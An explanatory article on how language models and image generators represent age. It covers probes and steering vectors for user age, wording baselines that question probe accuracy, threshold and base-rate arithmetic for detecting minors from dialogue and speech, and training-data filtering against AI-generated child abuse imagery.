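# Locating and controlling age representations inside generative models

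## What age means inside a generative model

Generative models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text or pictures and then produce new text or pictures of the same kind. A language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, takes in hints about the user's age, and those hints can affect its answers. An image generator gives every person it draws an apparent age. Researchers have begun to find where information about age is stored inside such models, and to alter or delete it, with mixed success.

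Age refers to a different quantity in each of the two kinds of model. User age is the age, or age group, that a language model attributes to the person writing to it. It is part of the user model, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as the inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta that anyone can download. They sorted users into four age groups: children under 13, adolescents from 13 to 17, adults from 18 to 64, and older adults. The model could infer age only from text, such as a mention of homework or grandchildren, slang, or the kind of help a user asked for.

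Depicted age is how old a person in a generated image appears to be. A generated person has no date of birth, so their age is only what viewers perceive, and viewers may disagree. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) therefore asked human raters to estimate how old the people in their generated images looked.

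Minor status, meaning whether a person is under 18, is harder to determine than either because it is a legal category with two values, while age is continuous. A person's face and writing don't change overnight when they turn 18. An estimator that is typically off by three years can tell a pensioner from a student but is close to useless at telling 17 from 19. Some adults also look or write like teenagers, and some teenagers look or write like adults, so even a perfect estimate of how old people seem would misclassify some of them.

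A study can easily miss this difficulty. Chen and colleagues had language models play users of a given age group, then asked GPT-4, a stronger model from OpenAI, to guess the group from the conversation. GPT-4 agreed with the assigned label 88% of the time. It confused children and adolescents in 6.9% of conversations and adults and older adults in 3.9%, which leaves little more than 1% for all other errors, including those across the boundary at 18. But few of the simulated adults were probably close to 18, because the adult group extends to 64 and a model told to play an adult will seldom write like someone who left school last month. That may be why 18 looks like the easiest of the three boundaries in these results.

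A user has an actual age, which a passport can confirm, but a drawn person does not, so someone has to set a rule. Creţu and colleagues count as a child any depiction of a human under 18, whether in a photograph, a painting or digital art, even if only part of the body is visible. This definition still leaves raters without a way to classify a face that could be 16 or 20.

### Why developers want to know

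Makers of chatbots want to treat teenagers differently from adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the ground that their developmental needs differ from those of adults. In August 2026 the company announced a separate service for teenagers in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically places users in it if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The service has stricter safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual or graphic content, and its rules bar the chatbot from using romantic language or encouraging emotional dependence.

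These measures depend on the system's estimate of a user's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that the system may use the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. The company concedes that the prediction "is not perfect". An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can get out by sending a live selfie or an identity document to an outside firm, so the correction relies on evidence from outside the conversation. A teenager whom the system takes for an adult loses the protections and has no comparable prompt to correct the mistake. The signals OpenAI gives as examples all come from the account and its use. The language model's own internal numbers may or may not give a better estimate, and outside researchers can study this only on models whose internals they can access.

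The concern is more serious with image generators because people use them to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess, in many jurisdictions even when it is AI-generated. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks CSAM worldwide, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That was 40% more than it had found in the whole of 2025. The figure is a minimum because it covers only images that reached the foundation's analysts, and the increase could reflect more images being made, more being found, or both. Developers want a generator that can draw adults of every age but cannot produce CSAM, and to build one they need some control over how the model represents age.

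### Activations and directions

Both sorts of model are neural networks, which work in layers. The first layer turns the input into a long list of numbers, each later layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list determines the output. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, it holds 5,120 numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The numbers are unlabeled, and there is no reason to expect any single one to represent age.

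Researchers usually look for an age direction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, so that it could be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. If the points for messages from older writers tended to lie further towards the upper right, that would be the age direction, and a point's position along it would give an estimate of the writer's age. Projection calculates this position by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results.

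In a two-dimensional example, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the invented activations are (4, 3) for a message from a retired teacher and (1, 2) for a message from a 15-year-old pupil. The teacher's activation projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and the pupil's to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The arithmetic is the same with 5,120 numbers, but the sum is longer. Each result is a position on a scale, and no point on that scale corresponds to age 18, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold.

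The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store properties as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, on which some features correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, on which all or nearly all of them do. Work on age needs only the weak version. Directions can still drift from one layer to the next or between languages, and the effect of pushing further along a direction can level off. Directions for different properties are also rarely at exact right angles, so moving an activation along one of them disturbs the others. This matters for age because a 15-year-old's messages differ from a retired teacher's in schooling, vocabulary and subject matter all at once.

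*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a particular model, place inside that model, definition of the feature and dataset. An "age direction" found in one layer of one chatbot, using four age groups in artificial conversations, is a fact about that combination and may not carry over to a newer model or to real teenagers.

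A property also doesn't have to lie along a straight line. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) explains that concepts whose strengths rise and fall together across the data can form curved structures. If age followed a curve in some model, a straight direction might track it well between 30 and 60 but badly between 15 and 20. A good average score would then hide the failure at the ages where the law separates minors from adults.

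### Inside an image generator

Image generators have activations too, in more places. Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Creţu and colleagues describe the three parts of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of these models. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. An autoencoder translates between ordinary pictures and a compressed version, the latent image, which takes less computation to process because it contains far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels. A denoiser does most of the image generation.

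Generation starts from a latent image that is pure noise. The denoiser takes this latent image and the encoded prompt and predicts which part of the image is noise, and the program subtracts some of that prediction. The process then repeats on the slightly cleaner result. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the latent image into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so one prompt can yield people of visibly different ages.

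A prompt for a portrait of a retired carpenter doesn't state an age, but the result will very likely show an old man. The text encoder supplies the association between "retired" and old age, and the denoiser produces the grey hair and lined face. Age is therefore present in at least two parts of the system in two different forms, and changing one may not change the other. This matters in practice because training the text encoder, the denoiser and the autoencoder is expensive, so developers usually train only the denoiser from scratch and use the other two ready-made. Even if a developer carefully keeps certain pictures out of the denoiser's training data, the text encoder will already have learned the matching words elsewhere.

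The denoiser also runs many times for a single picture, so a researcher looking for depicted age has to choose a denoising step as well as a layer. A researcher studying a language model does not face this choice in the same form.

### Composition

An image generator can draw a teapot made of moss even if its training data contained no such picture, as long as the data contained teapots and moss. Researchers call this composition, and for most purposes it is why the technology is useful.

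Removing every illegal image from the training data is not enough to prevent a model from generating CSAM. United States law defines CSAM by two components, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and a model that has learned each separately may be able to combine them. Creţu and colleagues conclude that developers must also remove at least one of the two components from the training data.

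Developers must choose which concept to remove, and each option has drawbacks. Removing people altogether is the most drastic. An earlier team trained a model on data without people and then could not get it to generate any images of them, harmful or harmless, but few customers want a generator with that limitation. Sexually explicit conduct is hard to filter because it is hard to define. Creţu and colleagues chose "person under 18" as the narrower and less ambiguous concept. Their choice is close to the recommendation of the child-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech is Human, which advise keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations.

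A generator that cannot depict children is no use for illustrating a school textbook or a family greeting card, though many developers might accept that limitation. A harder problem is that people do not look visibly different once they turn 18. A filter can catch toddlers fairly easily, but human viewers cannot tell 17-year-olds from young adults by their faces, so the filter will either let some minors through or remove many young adults.

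### Reading, changing, removing, checking

Research on age representations consists of four operations, which the teacher and the pupil can illustrate. Reading means estimating age from an activation. The teacher's projection was 4.8 and the pupil's was 2.2, so a threshold of 3.5, for example, classifies both correctly. In practice, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to learn the direction and the threshold from labelled examples.

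Changing the representation means shifting the activation while the model is running. Adding twice the direction to the pupil's activation gives (2.2, 3.6), which projects to 4.2, so the later layers receive an activation on the adult side of the cut. The added vector is called a steering vector. Chen and colleagues steered several user attributes, and some of the effects would have been hard for a user to notice. When they asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

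Removing means taking the age information out. In the toy example, subtracting each activation's projection along the direction leaves (1.12, −0.84) for the teacher and (−0.32, 0.24) for the pupil. Both now project to zero, so the old probe can no longer distinguish them. In image generators, this aim is called concept erasure, and it more often involves changing the model's parameters or excluding the concept from the training data.

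After removing a direction, we need to test whether the remaining activations still encode age. In the toy example, both activations now read zero along the removed direction, but they still lie 1.8 units apart at right angles to it. If position along that other line also varies with age, a new probe will find age again. Even attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States and elsewhere, so an image generator can't lawfully be tested by prompting for it. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) presents an alternative for adaptors, which are small files of weight changes that specialise a model for particular content. The method feeds random noise to models carrying such adaptors, records the denoiser's activations, and uses them to classify the adaptors without producing an image.

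## Reading a user's age from a language model's activations

Researchers train a probe for user age on conversations with users whose age group they know. They run each conversation through the language model, save the activation at one layer, and fit a simple classifier to these activations without changing the language model.

Much of the work on user age builds on the probes that Chen and colleagues trained on LLaMa2Chat-13B in 2024. GPT-3.5 and the Llama model itself wrote the role-played conversations, since real chat logs rarely include the user's date of birth. The released set has between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each of four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The accuracy of these probes is hard to interpret because the users were scripted.

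### How a probe works

The classifier is a logistic regression. It turns an activation x into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each of the 5,120 numbers in the activation, and b is a number that sets the threshold. The product w · x is the projection described in the example of the teacher and the pupil. Adding b gives the logit, which can take any value, and the rest of the formula converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half.

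With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3.5, the retired teacher has a logit of 4.8 − 3.5 = 1.3, so the probability that the writer is an older person is 0.79. The pupil has a logit of −1.3 and a probability of 0.21. Doubling both w and b would leave the threshold unchanged but move the probabilities to 0.93 and 0.07. During training, a program adjusts w and b in small steps to bring the probabilities closer to the known labels.

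A probe on LLaMa2Chat-13B has 5,121 parameters, more than the number of conversations it is trained on. It can therefore sort those conversations perfectly by accident, so only its accuracy on conversations outside the training set is meaningful.

A logistic probe separates two classes, but Chen and colleagues had four age groups. The usual solution is to train one probe per group to separate it from all the others, then choose the group whose probe gives the highest probability. This method treats the groups as unordered categories, so it doesn't use the fact that adolescents come between children and adults.

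The model computes an activation for every token, so the researcher also has to choose which token to use. For their reading probes, Chen and colleagues added a prompt about the user after the conversation and took the activation there. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small project that repeats the method on Llama-3.2-3B, uses the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is". The model is about to supply an age at that point, so any age information should be easy to find. Chen and colleagues' control probes, built for steering, use the activation at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to start an ordinary answer. These probes give a better idea of what age information is present when nobody has asked about age.

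The reading probes classified age correctly in 98% of conversations and the control probes in 96%. For both types of probe, accuracy was higher for age than for the other three attributes. Always guessing the most common age group would have been correct 25% of the time.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. The Llama-3.2-3B project trained a separate probe at each of the model's 28 layers, on 600 of the same age conversations. Accuracy rose towards the middle layers and stayed high in the later ones, with some probes reaching 95%. Early layers probably do worse because the last token's activation there still reflects mostly the token itself, and the network needs several layers to combine evidence from the whole conversation.

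In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues later found linear directions for user age in several open-weight chatbots (models whose parameters anyone can download), so the finding isn't limited to one model. They warn that subtle cues and confounding variables make the measurement delicate.

### What the wording gives away

An accuracy of 98% shows that the activations contain enough information to tell the four groups apart, but not that the model has inferred anything about the user. Activations also encode information about the words in the conversation, so if the scripted children keep mentioning dinosaurs, a probe can succeed by detecting that topic.

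Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier reaches from simple features of the input, without the language model. The ceiling is the best score that anything could reach from the complete input. The distance between them is the headroom, and only within it can a probe show that the model adds something. For a quantity T, simple features O and the full input I, the definitions are:

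floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

In each case the fraction is the share of the variation in T that O, or I, leaves unexplained on average. For categories such as age groups, Garg uses accuracy instead. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is then:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word counter has an accuracy of 0.94, a probe has 0.95, and the full text would support 0.99. Then U = (0.95 − 0.94) / (0.99 − 0.94) = 0.2, so the probe recovers only a fifth of the accuracy available beyond the word counter's.

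Garg's baseline for Chen and colleagues' conversations was a classifier that uses only the frequencies of single words, word pairs and short strings of letters. All its information about English and people comes from the training conversations. It did about as well as the probes.

| Attribute | Wording floor | Reading probe | Control probe | U (reading probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
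| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Garg had no way to estimate the ceiling for these data and so set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A better text classifier might raise the floor, which would lower U further.

The headroom for age is about two percentage points, so a score of 0.11 means the reading probe beat the word counter by only about 0.2 points, or one or two conversations in a test set of several hundred. The control probe for age has a U of −0.78, so it did worse than counting words. Garg cautions that such ratios are unstable when the headroom is this small and relies on the raw scores instead. These lead to the same conclusion, because the reading probe's 0.98 lies inside the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 0.99.

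The word counter still scored 0.98 for age when given only the user's turns, so it did not need the assistant's replies. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.93 when it was trained and tested on Llama's. Some of the cues that identify a child in these data therefore come from how GPT-3.5 writes children.

As Garg states, the scores can neither establish nor rule out a representation of user age in LLaMa2Chat-13B. The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't hold more information about age than the text does. If the wording reveals the age label, a model that represents its user in detail and a model that only tracks vocabulary can both score 98%. Telling them apart requires conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the label.

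Marks and Tegmark, whose 2023 results Garg re-examined, ran a test of this sort for truth. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons of numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish and English translations. A word counter trained in the same way scored 0.49, no better than chance, because the vocabulary of the first set doesn't help with the second. The probes scored 0.97, so they had found something more general than words. A comparable test for age might train probes on conversations about school and retirement, then test them on conversations that mention neither.

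Headroom can also shrink because the best achievable score falls. If messages from 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds hardly differ, even the full text supports only a modest score. A weak result near 18 would then reflect the messages rather than the model, and a better probe or a larger model could do little to improve it.

### Which cues move the estimate

Researchers can also test what a probe responds to by changing the text and watching the estimate. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a message about liking dinosaurs and candy activated the child direction, and a request for fun things to do in retirement activated the one for older adults. Removing words confirmed that the nouns were responsible. This would be expected if the probe mostly detected words, but a model that had inferred the user's age would also have to rely on such nouns.

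*What gives you away* (2026) is a more systematic attempt. It takes 48 neutral messages about topics such as travel, cooking and money and changes one feature at a time, for example by adding an emoji, some slang, a typo or the word "cheapest", to make 520 pairs of nearly identical messages. It then uses probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood to measure how far each edit moves the logit, first on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and later on three other models.

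Expanding contractions ("I'm" to "I am") and switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect on any of the five estimates, including age. The post otherwise comments mainly on the other four attributes, whose estimates changed easily. A single emoji shifted the gender logit by 0.62 on average, against 0.035 for random edits, and flipped the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Writing in lowercase or leaving out punctuation lowered the predicted education level in 7% of cases.

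An age estimate based on emoji, slang and careless punctuation, which many people expect from teenagers, would be wrong for anyone whose writing style doesn't match their age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a case in which six frontier models mistook a 17-year-old's formal exam answer for an adult's.

The minimal-pair study also traced the edits through the network by copying activations from one version of a message into the other, layer by layer. Information from emoji and explicit self-descriptions typically reached the last token around layer 16 of 28, which fits the rise in probe accuracy towards the middle layers.

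The other three models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, responded similarly to the edits, with rank correlations with the first model between 0.88 and 0.92. Different companies' models may have learned the same assumptions about people, or the similarity may come from the probes. The probes on all four models follow Chen and colleagues' method, and if they were trained on the same scripted conversations, they would share the stereotypes in those conversations regardless of the model. *What gives you away* includes no wording floor, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

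The gender probe gave a neutral message a 94% probability of coming from a man, and adding "as a mum of three" only lowered this to 50%. One commenter on the post suspected that this male default came from the probe and not the model. The author then asked the model directly for the user's gender after a single neutral message. It answered "male" 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the probe. So the model does seem to default to male, and the probe may add a small bias of its own.

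A default of this kind would be a serious problem for age. In the logistic formula, the default depends largely on b, which sets the threshold. A probe could correctly pick the younger of two writers every time and still put the line between adolescent and adult in the wrong place.

Estimates can also change mid-conversation, such as when a parent takes over the keyboard from a child. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested this with 96 artificial conversations in which the first two user messages came from one age group and the next three from another. The probe switched to the correct group almost immediately when the new user announced the change. Without an announcement, the switch took up to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

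The probe detected changes to an adolescent user immediately in every conversation, whether or not the change was announced. The model may be particularly good at recognizing adolescents. But in a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the age groups lay in a smooth sequence from youngest to oldest, so a conversation that mixes childish and adult messages might also fall in the middle, among the adolescents. In one unannounced change from a child to an adult, the probe still predicted an adolescent at the adult's second message. With only 12 conversations per target group and type of change, the data can't show which explanation is correct.

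### From stated cues to natural conversation

The transfer test that would be most informative for age has been run on other attributes. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on 2,500 scripted prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class outright. Each prompt also mentioned another person with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probe had to learn which description belonged to the user. An age probe would need the same precaution, because parents and teachers often write about children.

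The researchers then gave the models only a name or an occupation. For Magistral, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names almost perfectly, scoring 0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3, the estimated gender of people in each occupation correlated with the actual share of women in that job (rank correlation 0.87). A word counter trained on statements like "I'm a woman" would have had little relevant information in these tests. The results are therefore good evidence that such models represent their users' gender as more than vocabulary, though the study did not cover age.

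In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 15,000 messages that each open with a cue about the user and continue with an unrelated task. Probes trained on such messages had macro-F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on others of the same kind, depending on the model, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and counts rare categories as much as common ones.

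Two features of the data limit this result. The corpus was only partly natural, since it combined about 27,000 real chats with about 31,000 adversarial prompts. The labels also came from the model, because nobody knew the users' true attributes. Holmov and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, varied the wording and the order of the options, and treated the averaged answer as the model's belief. A low score therefore means that the probe disagreed with the model's answer, which in many short chats may have been little more than a guess.

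The activations did contain information about the user's age, however. Probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on those conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on explicit cues. The activations apparently represent an explicit statement of age differently from age information that builds up over a conversation, and a probe trained only on explicit statements does badly on natural conversations.

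Their own method looks for the part of an activation that carries the user model. One copy of the language model processes the conversation, and a learned projection compresses its activation into 128 numbers. A second copy has to reproduce the model's answers about the user from those numbers alone, without the conversation. Probes on the compressed version scored within four percentage points of probes on the full activation, so what the model infers about its user seems to fit into a small part of the activation space.

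Age is not among the 13 attributes in this study. Five are demographic (gender, continent, education, political orientation and income), and the others concern things like mood, intent and trust in AI. Education is the closest to age, but it only distinguishes school from university, so the size of the drop for age is unknown. However, the age probes of Chen and colleagues were also trained on users scripted to reveal an attribute, so they would probably show a drop too.

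Results on real text are another reason for caution. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested how well a GPT model could guess the attributes of real people from their writing. The model was right about age 66% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, and about gender 86% of the time, against 50%. Its probabilities for age had a slightly worse Brier score than the baseline's (0.53 against 0.50). This score measures the squared distance between stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Newer models may well do better, but age was one of the hardest attributes to guess in this test, even though it was the easiest of the four attributes to read from scripted conversations.

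The studies also differ in what they count as a correct reading. A probe trained on the model's own answers reads the model's estimate of a user's age, even when that estimate is wrong. This is the right target for auditing how a chatbot treats people, but an age check needs the user's actual age.

### Decoders that answer questions

Asking a model for its estimate of a user's age is the simplest way to learn it, but this can fail badly with small models. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, Llama-3.2-3B overwhelmingly answered "child" when prompted to choose among the four age groups, whatever the conversation, although probes on the same model were highly accurate. The model may have had an estimate that it could not express, or the probes may have been picking up vocabulary that the model never turned into an estimate.

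A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced a more flexible tool called LatentQA, in which a second language model, the decoder, receives the first model's activations and a question in plain English, then answers in words. The decoder is trained on activations paired with questions and answers. If the training questions are varied enough, it can learn to answer new ones.

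Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a research organisation, applied this to user models in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. To find out what a model assumes about a user without asking it outright, they infer its "revealed beliefs" from its answers to other questions. For example, if a user asks what to wear to a wedding and the chatbot recommends a dress, the answer reveals an assumption about gender. The researchers generate several answers to such questions, use another model to classify which attribute each answer presupposes, and average the results.

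To build the training set, the researchers drew up 80 categories of user attributes, wrote system prompts (background instructions to the chatbot) that directly or indirectly reveal an attribute's value, and added user questions whose answers should depend on that value. They kept only the cases in which the model's output reflected the intended value, and did so more strongly than without the system prompt. This left about 79,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 110,000 for the 70B version. The researchers kept six categories out of training, including age group, so the decoder has to answer questions about age by generalising from other attributes, such as how often a user exercises.

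The decoders generalised to attributes outside the training set and often did better than asking the model directly. On PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants filled in a demographic survey, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder's answers matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

The decoder's answers follow the model's beliefs about the user's gender more closely than the facts, and this gap between 61% and 73% suggests that the decoder is at least partly reading those beliefs. The decoder is itself a capable language model, so it might instead recover the words of the conversation from the activations and infer the gender from them. It would then have no particular reason to repeat the other model's mistakes. But two language models with similar training may make the same mistakes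 independently, which weakens the argument.

The comparison on real conversations is harder for age. The PRISM survey recorded participants' ages, but Choi and colleagues could not find follow-up questions that revealed what the model had inferred about attributes other than gender without heavily biasing the answer. Even for gender, asking for a story about the user almost always produced a female main character. Age seems especially prone to this bias, since a question about driving licences or pensions already suggests that the user is an adult.

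Other groups have since broadened the approach. Anthropic's *activation oracles* are decoders meant to answer questions about activations in general. The researchers used them to extract a secret word from a model that had learned to hint at it without stating it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, so the model's own outputs supply the training signal. The assistant can reveal user attributes, among other things. A developer could ask any of these decoders about a user's age, but would need to check the answers against users of known age, as with a probe.

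### Age as a number

Four age groups are a crude scale, and legal age limits vary between 13, 16, 18 and 21 depending on the country and the activity. A probe that estimated age in years would let a developer apply any of these limits without retraining it. Such a probe simply drops the squeezing step from the logistic formula and uses w · x + b directly as its estimate. Researchers usually score it by R², the share of the variation in true ages that its predictions explain.

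Language models encode information about when people lived and when works appeared, and probes can read it. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on Llama-2 to predict dates from names, and Garg compared their published scores with a baseline that used only the names' spelling. For historical figures, spelling alone reached an R² of 0.60, while the probes reached 0.79 on the 7B model and 0.83 on the 70B model, closing 46% and 58% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score. For songs, films and other entertainment, spelling reached only 0.16, while the probes reached 0.79 and 0.89 on the same two models.

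Those dates are facts about famous people and works that appeared many times in the models' training data, whereas a model must infer an anonymous user's age from faint clues. The smooth sequence of age groups in Llama-3.2-3B's activations suggests a continuous scale for users too, but the labels covered only four broad groups, so the sequence does not show whether the scale can separate one year from the next.

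A regression probe with a high R² can still misjudge a user's age by several years. Its typical error is the standard deviation of the true ages multiplied by the square root of 1 − R². Suppose the ages of a chatbot's users had a standard deviation of 15 years, and a probe for user age did as well as the best probe for historical figures, which had an R² of 0.83. Its typical error would be 15 × √0.17, or about six years. Reducing that error to one year would require an R² of about 0.996.

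## Deciding whether a user is under 18

An age estimator gives each user a score, and the developer chooses a threshold that determines which users get the service for minors. Any threshold can wrongly give a minor the adult service or an adult the restricted one. Moving it reduces one error and increases the other, so the developer has to decide how many adults to inconvenience to protect one more minor. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) points out that the American, European and British legal rules it lists specify no acceptable error rate.

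### Thresholds and base rates

If a service has 1,000,000 users and 5% of them are minors, a detector that catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults will flag 45,000 of the 50,000 minors and 95,000 of the 950,000 adults. Only about a third of the flagged users are minors, because adults outnumber minors by 19 to 1.

The share of minors among all users is the base rate, b. If r is the share of minors that the detector catches (its recall) and f is the share of adults it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged users who really are minors, the precision, is:

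precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The detector's precision is 0.32 when 5% of users are minors (b = 0.05) and 0.90 when half are (b = 0.5). A test set that is half minors therefore makes a detector look much better than it would on a service used mostly by adults.

The errors also gather near 18. Suppose that an estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, which would be very good for text. The chance of a wrong decision then depends on the user's actual age:

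| Actual age | Wrong decision, threshold at 18 | Wrong decision, threshold at 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% |
| 19 | 37% | 75% |
| 25 | 1% | 9% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Setting the threshold at 21 protects most 17-year-olds but denies three quarters of 19-year-olds the adult service. An overall error rate hides this if few of the people tested are close to 18.

### Detecting minors from dialogue

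A probe to identify users under 18 is worth building only if it beats detectors that don't need the model's activations. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such detector, which uses an ordinary language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a program that controls its input and what it must return.

The program first decides whether the situation calls for an age estimate. The model then has to attribute every clue to the right person, since a user who mentions homework may be a parent. It must back direct evidence with a short quotation from the dialogue, and it can check its reading for consistency against up to three similar labelled cases. Strong clues, such as a school assignment or a stable adult responsibility, count for more than weak ones like emotional tone. A second language model proposed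 25 revisions to the instructions, and the program kept only those that passed checks on separate validation dialogues, accepting 11.

The researchers built 8,328 artificial Chinese dialogues, about half based on requests for emotional support and half on school textbooks and adult courses. They deliberately made the adults hard to tell from minors by including university students and people preparing for professional exams. Users stated their life stage outright in the training dialogues but only implied it in the 1,665 test dialogues. This test is much harder than the one used for Chen and colleagues' probes, on which a word counter did equally well.

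The first two columns below are the published scores. The other two are calculated from them, using the test set's even split between minors and adults and then the 5% base rate from the earlier example.

| Detector | Precision in the test | Recall | Adults wrongly flagged | Precision at 5% minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-RoBERTa, a text classifier trained on the dialogues | 67% | 64% | 31% | 10% |
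| Aegis-Guard, a safety classifier trained on the dialogues | 90% | 53% | 6% | 31% |
| Gemini, asked directly | 83% | 88% | 18% | 21% |
| Gemini with the full program | 94% | 90% | 6% | 43% |

The full program flags about a third as many adults as the direct question does and catches slightly more minors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the direct question. But on a real service where 5% of users are minors, most of the people it flagged would be adults.

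The test is probably a poor measure of how well the detector classifies 17- and 18-year-olds. In the half of the data based on courses, the label follows the level of the course or exam, so the detector mainly has to separate school from university, but many people turn 18 while still at school. Fifty adult volunteers judged 40 of the test dialogues, ranging from easy to hard, and got 73% right, falling to 55% on the five that the researchers classed as boundary cases. If those labels are correct, people do little better than chance on such dialogues, and the text may not contain enough information to tell whether the user is under 18.

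When the evidence is insufficient, the program classifies the user as an adult. Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not verify that the user is an adult, and suggest that a real service could ask for clarification or apply a cautious policy instead. The choice matters because a teenager who asks for a recipe gives the detector no evidence of their age.

### Detecting children from speech

Young children often talk to chatbots instead of typing, and a voice contains clues to age that text lacks. Stewart and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models that accept audio can use these clues. They gave recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10, and of 250 pupils aged roughly 8 to 11, to models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. For each clip, they asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, and they asked each question three times.

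The models placed the children above 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their usable answers, depending on the model and the recordings. Both extremes come from OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and the same set of pupils, with the low figure for clips of about 30 seconds and the high one for about the first six seconds. Every model that answered also placed some of the children above 18. Since no speaker was 13 or older, the study can't show how the models would handle a 17-year-old, but misjudging an 8-year-old is a more basic failure than misjudging a 17-year-old.

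Part of the explanation is that the models get only weak evidence of age from a voice. Gemini's estimates rose with the children's real ages (correlations of 0.54 to 0.65), but on scripted clips they were off by 1.5 years on average, compared with 1.1 years if it had answered "seven" for every child. The models did even worse with transcripts of the same speech. Given 30 seconds of transcript, Gemini and the OpenAI model each put more than half of the pupils above 13. Many voice products still convert speech to text before it reaches the language model, so they discard the voice, which is the more useful evidence.

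The wording of the question also affected the answers. When asked whether the speaker was over 13, Nvidia's Nemotron said yes for 39.5% of the clips of spontaneous speech from the younger group, but when asked for the speaker's age, it gave a number above 13 for only 8.9%. Across all models, 3.2% of paired answers put the same speaker over 18 but not over 13, which is impossible. Treating a user as 13 or older only when the yes-or-no answer and the numerical estimate agreed on this brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and study.

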